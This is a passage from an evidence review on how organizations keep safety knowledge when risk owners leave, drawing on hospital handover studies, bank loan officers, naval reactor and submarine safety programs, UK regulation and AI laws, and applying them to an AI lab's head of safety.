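Each hospital recorded errors for six months, spent six months introducing the program, and then recorded errors again over the same months a year later. Residents attended a two-hour workshop and practiced in role-plays, and senior doctors watched real handovers and gave feedback. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, a drop of 23 percent. Errors that harmed patients fell by 30 percent, from 4.7 to 3.3. Unpreventable harm hardly changed, as one would expect if better handovers caused the improvement. Handovers took about two and a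 half minutes per patient both before and after.

The study had no control group, so something else could have reduced errors over the same period. A single outside cause is less likely, though, because the hospitals started the program at different times. The nurses who looked for errors knew whether the program had started, while the doctors who classified the errors did not. Those doctors agreed with each other only about 70 percent of the time.

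Handovers improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. One hospital cut its errors from 54 to 30 per 100 admissions, and without it the overall drop would have been about 17 percent. Diagnostic errors, probably the ward errors most like a mistaken judgment about a threshold, fell by more than a third. Medication errors, which made up about half of the total at the start, barely changed.

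A later study, *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (2022), covered 32 hospitals and several specialties, with outside coaches visiting or advising for 18 months. Adverse events that residents linked to handovers fell by 47 percent, but the residents reported these events themselves, after training in a program meant to prevent them. In a smaller study of orthopedic surgery, *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, 60 percent of the staff who answered a survey thought the program had reduced errors and near misses, but the records of about 2,000 patients showed no significant change in readmissions, infections, blood clots or delirium. The study may have been too small to detect a modest benefit, but a lab shouldn't judge a handover by asking people whether it went well.

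The fifth step, the receiver's summary, offers a better check. In the 32 hospitals, the share of spoken handovers in which the receiver summarized the patient's case rose from 31 to 83 percent. Suppose the lab's new head of safety summarizes the Model B decision as a rule that the lab ignores a bad run if two engineers object. The outgoing head can reply that the objection wasn't enough, and that the run was invalid because the instructions gave away part of the answer. A written note gives the outgoing head no chance to correct such a misunderstanding. However, the hospitals introduced all the steps at once, along with the training, so nobody knows how much this one contributed.

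### Is a change of doctor dangerous in itself?

The I-PASS studies mostly concern handovers between shifts, after which the outgoing doctor usually comes back. The handover at the end of a rotation is more like a change of risk owner, because residents move to another department and a new group takes over their patients.

Denson, Jensen and colleagues (2016), in *Association between end-of-rotation resident transition in care and mortality among hospitalized patients*, examined 230,701 discharges from ten American veterans' hospitals. Patients were more likely to die in the hospital if their intern, a first-year resident, changed during their stay, either alone or along with a more senior resident. If only the senior resident changed, hospital deaths did not differ significantly, though deaths within 30 and 90 days were higher in all three groups.

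Most of the raw difference in deaths came from differences between the patients. Among those whose intern changed, 21.5 percent died within 90 days, compared with 13.5 percent of those whose intern did not. After adjustment for age, illness, length of stay and other factors, the odds of death were only 14 percent higher. A patient who stays two weeks is about seven times as likely to be in hospital on a monthly changeover day as one who stays two days, and people who stay longer tend to be sicker. Denson and colleagues therefore also compared patients admitted in the two days before a changeover with patients admitted two weeks later, and found no significant difference in deaths.

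*Analysis of Resident and Attending Physician End-of-Rotation Changeover Days* (Manzoor, Sundrelingam and colleagues, 2023) covered 95,282 patients at four Toronto hospitals. It compared patients whose residents changed on the first Monday after admission with patients whose residents stayed the same that day. About 2.4 percent of the first group and 2.5 percent of the second died within a week. Patients who went through a changeover stayed about five hours longer, and fewer patients went home on changeover day. New doctors may hesitate to discharge someone they have just met. If so, the change mostly caused delay, and a new risk owner might likewise postpone a release while learning why the last one went ahead.

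The Toronto hospitals also tried staggering the changes. Until 2013, senior physicians and residents changed on the same Monday. After that, the senior physicians changed on a Wednesday or Thursday, so that someone who knew the patients could help the new residents. The extra length of stay linked to a changeover fell from 5 to 2 percent, but the drop could be due to chance. The gap was also only two or three days, so we can infer little from it about a lab that replaces its head of safety one year and its senior testers the next.

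Only one of these studies, *Effect of intraoperative handovers of anesthesia care on mortality* (Meersch, Weiss and colleagues, 2022), randomly assigned handovers. Its 1,817 surgical patients in Germany either kept the same anesthetist throughout a long operation or had another take over partway through. Within 30 days, 30 percent of the handover group had died, returned to the hospital or had serious complications, compared with 33 percent of those who kept the same anesthetist. The difference was not statistically significant, even though the hospitals did not use a standard handover procedure.

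*Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes* (Zou, Chen and Zhang, 2026) combined this trial with 13 observational studies and found that handovers were associated with a 44 percent higher risk of death or complications. But difficult operations are more likely to run past the end of a shift and so to involve a handover, and statistical adjustment may not fully correct for this. The trial is better evidence on whether handovers cause harm, at least in anesthesia, where the incoming doctor can see the patient's vital signs on a screen and the surgeon stays in the room.

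Handovers may do more harm in hard cases, but the evidence conflicts. *Assessment of Care Handoffs Among Hospitalist Physicians and 30-Day Mortality* (Farid, Tsugawa and Jena, 2021) compared older patients admitted near the end of a doctor's block of working days with those admitted near the start. In both groups, 10.6 percent died within 30 days. Among the quarter of patients at highest risk, 27.8 percent of those admitted near the end died, compared with 26.8 percent of those admitted near the start. A French study of intensive care, *Impact of Resident Rotations on Critically Ill Patient Outcomes*, found no overall effect either, but more deaths among the less severe cases after residents rotated. At least one of these subgroup results may be due to chance.

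These results suggest that changing the person in charge does little measurable harm when records are current, colleagues stay and the new person can examine the patient. A new head of safety can likewise rerun a test on a model that still exists, but will find it harder to recover the predecessor's reasons for granting an exception, because there is nothing left to examine.

### Loan officers with time and a reason to help

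In a hospital handover, both people still work for the same employer. When a risk owner resigns to join a rival, the lab faces the added risk that they may not make the effort to pass on what they know. Drexler and Schoar (2014) studied this problem in *Do Relationships Matter*, using BancoEstado, the largest lender to small businesses in Chile. Its loan officers visited borrowers, estimated their income and kept much of what they learned in their heads. Between 2006 and 2008, some officers fell seriously ill, took maternity leave or resigned, and the bank dismissed others.

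Officers' opportunity to brief a replacement depended on how they left. Those who suddenly fell ill had no time, while those the bank dismissed might have had time but had little reason to help. In a normal month, about 6 percent of clients received a new loan from the bank. The third column shows how far that share fell after each type of departure.

| Departure | Time and reason to pass on information | Fall in new loans, percentage points | Rise in missed payments, percentage points | Officers |
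|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illness | Reason, but no time | 1.19 | 0.95 | 32 |
| Maternity leave | Both | 1.03 | 0.76 | 33 |
| Dismissal | Perhaps time, but little reason | 1.77 | 0.92 | 26 |
| Resignation | Both | Almost none | 1.16 | 15 |

After a loan officer resigned, clients got credit about as easily as before, even those with small loans or poor credit scores, who depended most on the officer's personal knowledge. Most officers who resigned had reportedly accepted offers from other banks. They usually gave a few weeks' notice, and Drexler and Schoar were told that these officers cooperated to protect their reputations. Chilean banks hired from a small pool of specialists who knew one another, and an officer whose old loans went bad soon after the move would look incompetent.

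AI safety is also a small field, so a departing head of safety has a similar reason to leave things in order. But a lab may cut off a departing employee's access on the day they announce a move to a competitor, to protect its secrets. The person would then have a reason to help but no time, like the officers who fell ill. To benefit from the Chilean result, the lab would need to let them spend their notice period answering questions, perhaps without access to new research.

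The evidence for resignations comes from only 15 officers, so a moderate loss of credit could have gone undetected. The handovers weren't perfect, since missed payments rose more after resignations than after any other type of departure. Most clients who missed payments seem to have caught up, because defaults did not rise.

Maternity leave doesn't fit the theory well. Officers had months to prepare and good reason to cooperate, yet new loans fell almost as much as they did after an illness. This was partly because officers had arranged more loans for their clients just before going on leave, so fewer clients needed one afterwards. The officers had used what they knew before they left instead of passing it on. A head of safety with a known leaving date could do the same by first settling the exceptions and disputed test results that only they fully understand.

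The large fall after dismissals may not be a loss. Drexler and Schoar think some dismissed officers had been hiding bad loans by renewing them, which their replacements refused to do. The successors' lack of loyalty to past decisions was useful, as it was with the rotating loan officers in Argentina.

### The Navy's eight-year term

A long term in office means fewer handovers. The best-known example is the director of Naval Reactors, who is responsible for the nuclear reactors that power American submarines and aircraft carriers. Hyman Rickover founded the program and ran it for more than three decades. When he retired in 1982, President Reagan signed an executive order setting the rules for Rickover's successors.

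The order, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, requires the director to have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion. The director serves for eight years, and the secretaries of the Navy and of Energy can shorten or extend the term only if both agree. The same person runs the program in both departments. In December 2025, Congress restated that the order stays in force until a law changes it, so a president can't withdraw it alone (U.S. Code, *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*, 2025).

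Suppose, as before, that each handover passes on 80 percent of the unwritten reasons for past decisions. Over eight years, an organization that changes its risk owner once keeps 80 percent of those reasons, while one that changes every two years keeps about 41 percent (0.8⁴). The first organization is also likely to have the same risk owner when a decision made in the second year turns out badly in the sixth.

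An eight-year term does not guarantee eight years of service. Frank Caldwell served from August 2015 to January 2024 (Randall, 2024, *Naval Reactors Conducts Change of Command*), but his predecessor, John Richardson, left after less than three years to become head of the Navy. Caldwell's successor, Bill Houston, told the Senate that he was in the first year of "an eight-year tenure" (Houston, 2024).

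The Navy credits the program with decades of operation without a reactor accident. That record can't show what the eight-year term contributed, because Naval Reactors also trains its own operators, controls its designs and employs many engineers for whole careers. There is also no similar program with short-term directors for comparison. The Navy combines long service at the top of the technical organization with rapid turnover in carrier crews.

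Long service can also weaken judgment, as it did among Argentina's loan officers, and eight years is long enough for a director to become attached to old decisions. An organization that adopts long terms therefore needs someone other than the director to check the evidence. SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety program, does this for the parts that keep water out and let a submarine surface in an emergency.

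### What SUBSAFE keeps when people leave

The submarine Thresher sank in April 1963 with 129 people aboard. The Navy immediately limited how deep its submarines could dive, according to Navy testimony published by SpaceRef. A court of inquiry produced 166 findings of fact and 19 recommendations, which the Navy incorporated into SUBSAFE and its other requirements after a technical evaluation.

Under SUBSAFE, a submarine's builder has to show measurements, test results and inspection records for each critical part, because certification can't rest on reputation or experience alone. A technical authority separate from the program manager decides whether the evidence meets the standard, so a manager under pressure to deliver a submarine can't waive the requirement. At NASA before the Challenger accident, by contrast, Lawrence Mulloy could impose a launch constraint and then waive it himself.

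Staff also take annual training that covers the loss of the Thresher in 1963. Almost none of them remember the accident, but they all learn why the rules exist. This could help preserve the habit of distrusting reassuring explanations, a habit NASA seems to have partly lost between its two shuttle accidents.

From 1915 to 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. It has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since. The Scorpion, which sank in 1968, had not been certified. Designs, materials and navigation also improved over those decades, so SUBSAFE doesn't account for the whole difference. NASA studied the program, and its *NNBE Progress Report* (2003) describes an exchange in which the agency and the Navy compared safety practices in human spaceflight and submarines.

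An AI lab could copy the separation of roles more easily than the certification. Engineers know what a sound weld looks like, and the standard changes slowly. But a lab's tests can go out of date within a year, so a future head of safety would often have to decide both what counts as adequate evidence and whether the lab has it.

### British rules for bankers and reactor operators

British financial regulators have made the handover a legal duty. They must approve appointments to a bank's most senior posts, including chief risk officer. The Financial Conduct Authority's rulebook requires the bank to take all reasonable steps to give each new senior manager the information they would reasonably expect to need, including possible rule breaches and regulators' unresolved concerns. Its guidance recommends that the handover include judgment and opinion as well as facts and figures, and an assessment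 of which issues matter most.

The duty falls on the bank, so it still applies if the departing manager is uncooperative or already working for a competitor. A bank that waits until someone resigns may have few reasonable steps left to take. It can prepare by keeping the handover note up to date while the person is still in the job.

Another rule limits how long a post can go without an approved holder. As it stood in July 2025, someone could cover a senior manager's temporary or unexpected absence for up to 12 weeks without the regulators' approval. That month the regulators proposed letting the stand-in stay longer if the bank had applied for approval of a permanent holder within the 12 weeks. The change would reduce the temptation to rush an appointment, but it would also let someone the regulators have not vetted stay in the post longer.

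The vacancies at Silicon Valley Bank and in OpenAI's preparedness post would have far exceeded the British 12-week limit. But there seems to be no study of whether that limit or the handover duty has improved banks' decisions.

In Britain, condition 36 of the standard nuclear site license requires an operator to control any change to its organizational structure or resources that could affect safety. Before making a change, the operator must grade it by its importance to safety and explain in writing why it would be safe. For more significant changes, the Office for Nuclear Regulation may ask to see the explanation and can block them. Operators also keep a "nuclear baseline", a record of the posts and skills they need to run the site safely.

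Such a rule might have helped BP's Macondo team before its 2010 reorganization, and OpenAI before it reorganized its safety teams in July 2026. An equivalent of condition 36 would have required OpenAI to write down who was responsible for each threshold judgment before and after the change, and whether the new people were ready.

The rule can't require an assessment before a resignation, because the operator doesn't propose that change. The baseline is more useful in that case. If the lab already has a list of the skills it can't operate without, it can check on the day someone resigns whether anyone else has them, and postpone a release if nobody does.

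### Scoring the loss before it happens

The Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company in the United States, developed a way to decide which departures to prepare for. It scores each post from 1 to 5 on how likely the holder is to leave soon and from 1 to 5 on how hard that person would be to replace, then multiplies the two scores.

Suppose the invented lab scores two posts. The head of safety gets a 4 for receiving regular offers from rivals and a 5 for being the only person who knows how the lab weighed its past exceptions. The administrator of the testing software gets a 5 for planning to leave within months, but a 2 on the second measure because the software is standard and several colleagues can run it.

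| Post | Likelihood of departure | Difficulty of replacement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of safety | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Testing software administrator | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Head of safety, with a bonus for staying | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Head of safety, with a trained deputy | 4 | 3 | 12 |

The administrator is more likely to leave, but the lab should prepare for the head of safety's departure first. The last two rows show how the score can help compare remedies. In this example, training a deputy lowers the score more than paying the head of safety to stay, and the lab would still have the deputy if the bonus failed.

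The scores are only rough, because a rating of 4 doesn't mean that someone is twice as likely to leave as a person rated 2. A near-irreplaceable person who seems certain to stay scores only 5 (1 × 5), below someone who is moderately likely to leave and fairly easy to replace, who scores 6 (3 × 2). The Authority developed the method mainly for retirements, which employers can often predict years ahead. A lab may get no warning before a rival hires its head of safety, so it would be safer to assume that everyone in a senior safety post is highly likely to leave and rank the posts by how hard their holders would be to replace.

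The score also treats departures as independent. If the head of safety and the deputy are close colleagues, the same rival may hire both. A lab that has trained only the deputy to take over would then lose the head and the backup at about the same time.

### What AI law requires

None of the main new AI laws and agreements seems to require continuity in risk posts. They mostly require a developer to have a safety process and, in some cases, someone responsible for it.

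California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including a description of their internal governance. A company must publish its reasons when it makes a material change to the framework, but it has no similar duty when it replaces the person who interprets it. The law also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing these risks if they report serious dangers, which may keep some of them from being forced out.

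SB 53 could still support continuity indirectly, because California can penalize a company for failing to follow its own framework. If a company's framework promised a handover for every new head of safety, the state could enforce that promise. But the risk of a penalty also gives the company's lawyers a reason to leave such promises out.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, but it set no minimum term, so a company could have replaced them every month. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December with agreed amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

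Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to assign responsibility for overseeing severe risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance. They also agree to give the people responsible adequate resources. The code sets no minimum term and requires no handover, but it does require companies to keep safety documents for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. Even after several changes of risk leader, the current one should therefore be able to find those documents, though nobody who can explain them may still work there.

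The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Those standards could include handovers or limits on vacancies, but the commitments reported so far are only to have the teams and auditors. An outside auditor who outlasts a head of safety could also pass some institutional memory to the next one.

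### What to do when the risk owner may leave tomorrow

The table ranks the mechanisms by the strength of the evidence that they prevent bad decisions or loss of knowledge. The last column rates how well each would suit a lab whose head of safety might leave for a rival within days. The ranking is a matter of judgment, particularly in the lower half, where nobody has measured the effects.

| Mechanism | Evidence | Fit to a sudden departure |
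|---|---|---|
| Structured handover, with the receiver explaining it back | Fewer errors in a nine-hospital study, with mixed results elsewhere | Good if the lab practices it regularly, poor if it waits for a resignation |
| Notice period with a reason to help | One careful study, but only 15 resignations | Good if the lab lets the person keep talking to colleagues |
| Separate technical authority and annual training | SUBSAFE's long record, with many other changes over the same years | Very good, since both remain when one person leaves |
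| Overlap with a successor or deputy | Indirect, from audit partners who shadow their predecessors; little sign of benefit from a few days' overlap in Toronto | Very good if a deputy is always in place |
| Long fixed term | The record of one unusual program | Poor, because an employee can still resign |
| Assessment before a reorganization | Accidents that followed unassessed changes | Poor for the resignation, good for the reshuffle after it |
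| Limit on temporary cover | No measured effect | Good against a long vacancy |
| Knowledge-loss score | No measured effect | Fair, as a guide to which posts need a deputy |

The I-PASS steps are well supported but not always practical, because they require two people in the same conversation, and a head of safety who leaves overnight may never meet the successor. If a stand-in covers the gap, the knowledge passes through two handovers. If each preserves 80 percent of it, only 64 percent reaches the permanent successor.

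The lab can avoid some of this loss by holding the handover before anyone resigns. Once a month, the head of safety could take a deputy through the five steps, starting from the decision records, and have the deputy explain the hardest cases back. If the head leaves on a random day, the deputy will on average be about two weeks out of date, compared with about six weeks if the briefings were every three months. The deputy should also make some of the smaller decisions, because people learn much more from practice than from listening to explanations.

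One deputy isn't enough if the leader and the deputy might leave together. A second person from a different team, or a member of the board's safety committee, could attend some of the briefings. OpenAI's advisory group could help in the same way if its one-year terms ended at different times and each new chair had to explain the open decisions back to the previous chair.

Fixed terms at a lab can't hold an employee who wants to leave, but they can make it harder for a chief executive to remove a head of safety after an unwelcome decision, provided that ending the term early needs the board's agreement. The Naval Reactors rule offers similar protection, since neither secretary can end the director's term alone. Where dismissal is a bigger worry than resignation, this protection could matter more than continuity.

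The lab also needs to settle who has authority as soon as its head of safety resigns. Its policy could name a stand-in who can stop a release immediately but needs the board's consent to approve one that crosses a capability threshold. If the post were still vacant after, say, 12 weeks, such releases would halt until the lab appointed a permanent head of safety. This would give the company a commercial reason to fill the post quickly, but also to choose someone likely to approve releases, so the appointment should also need the board's approval.
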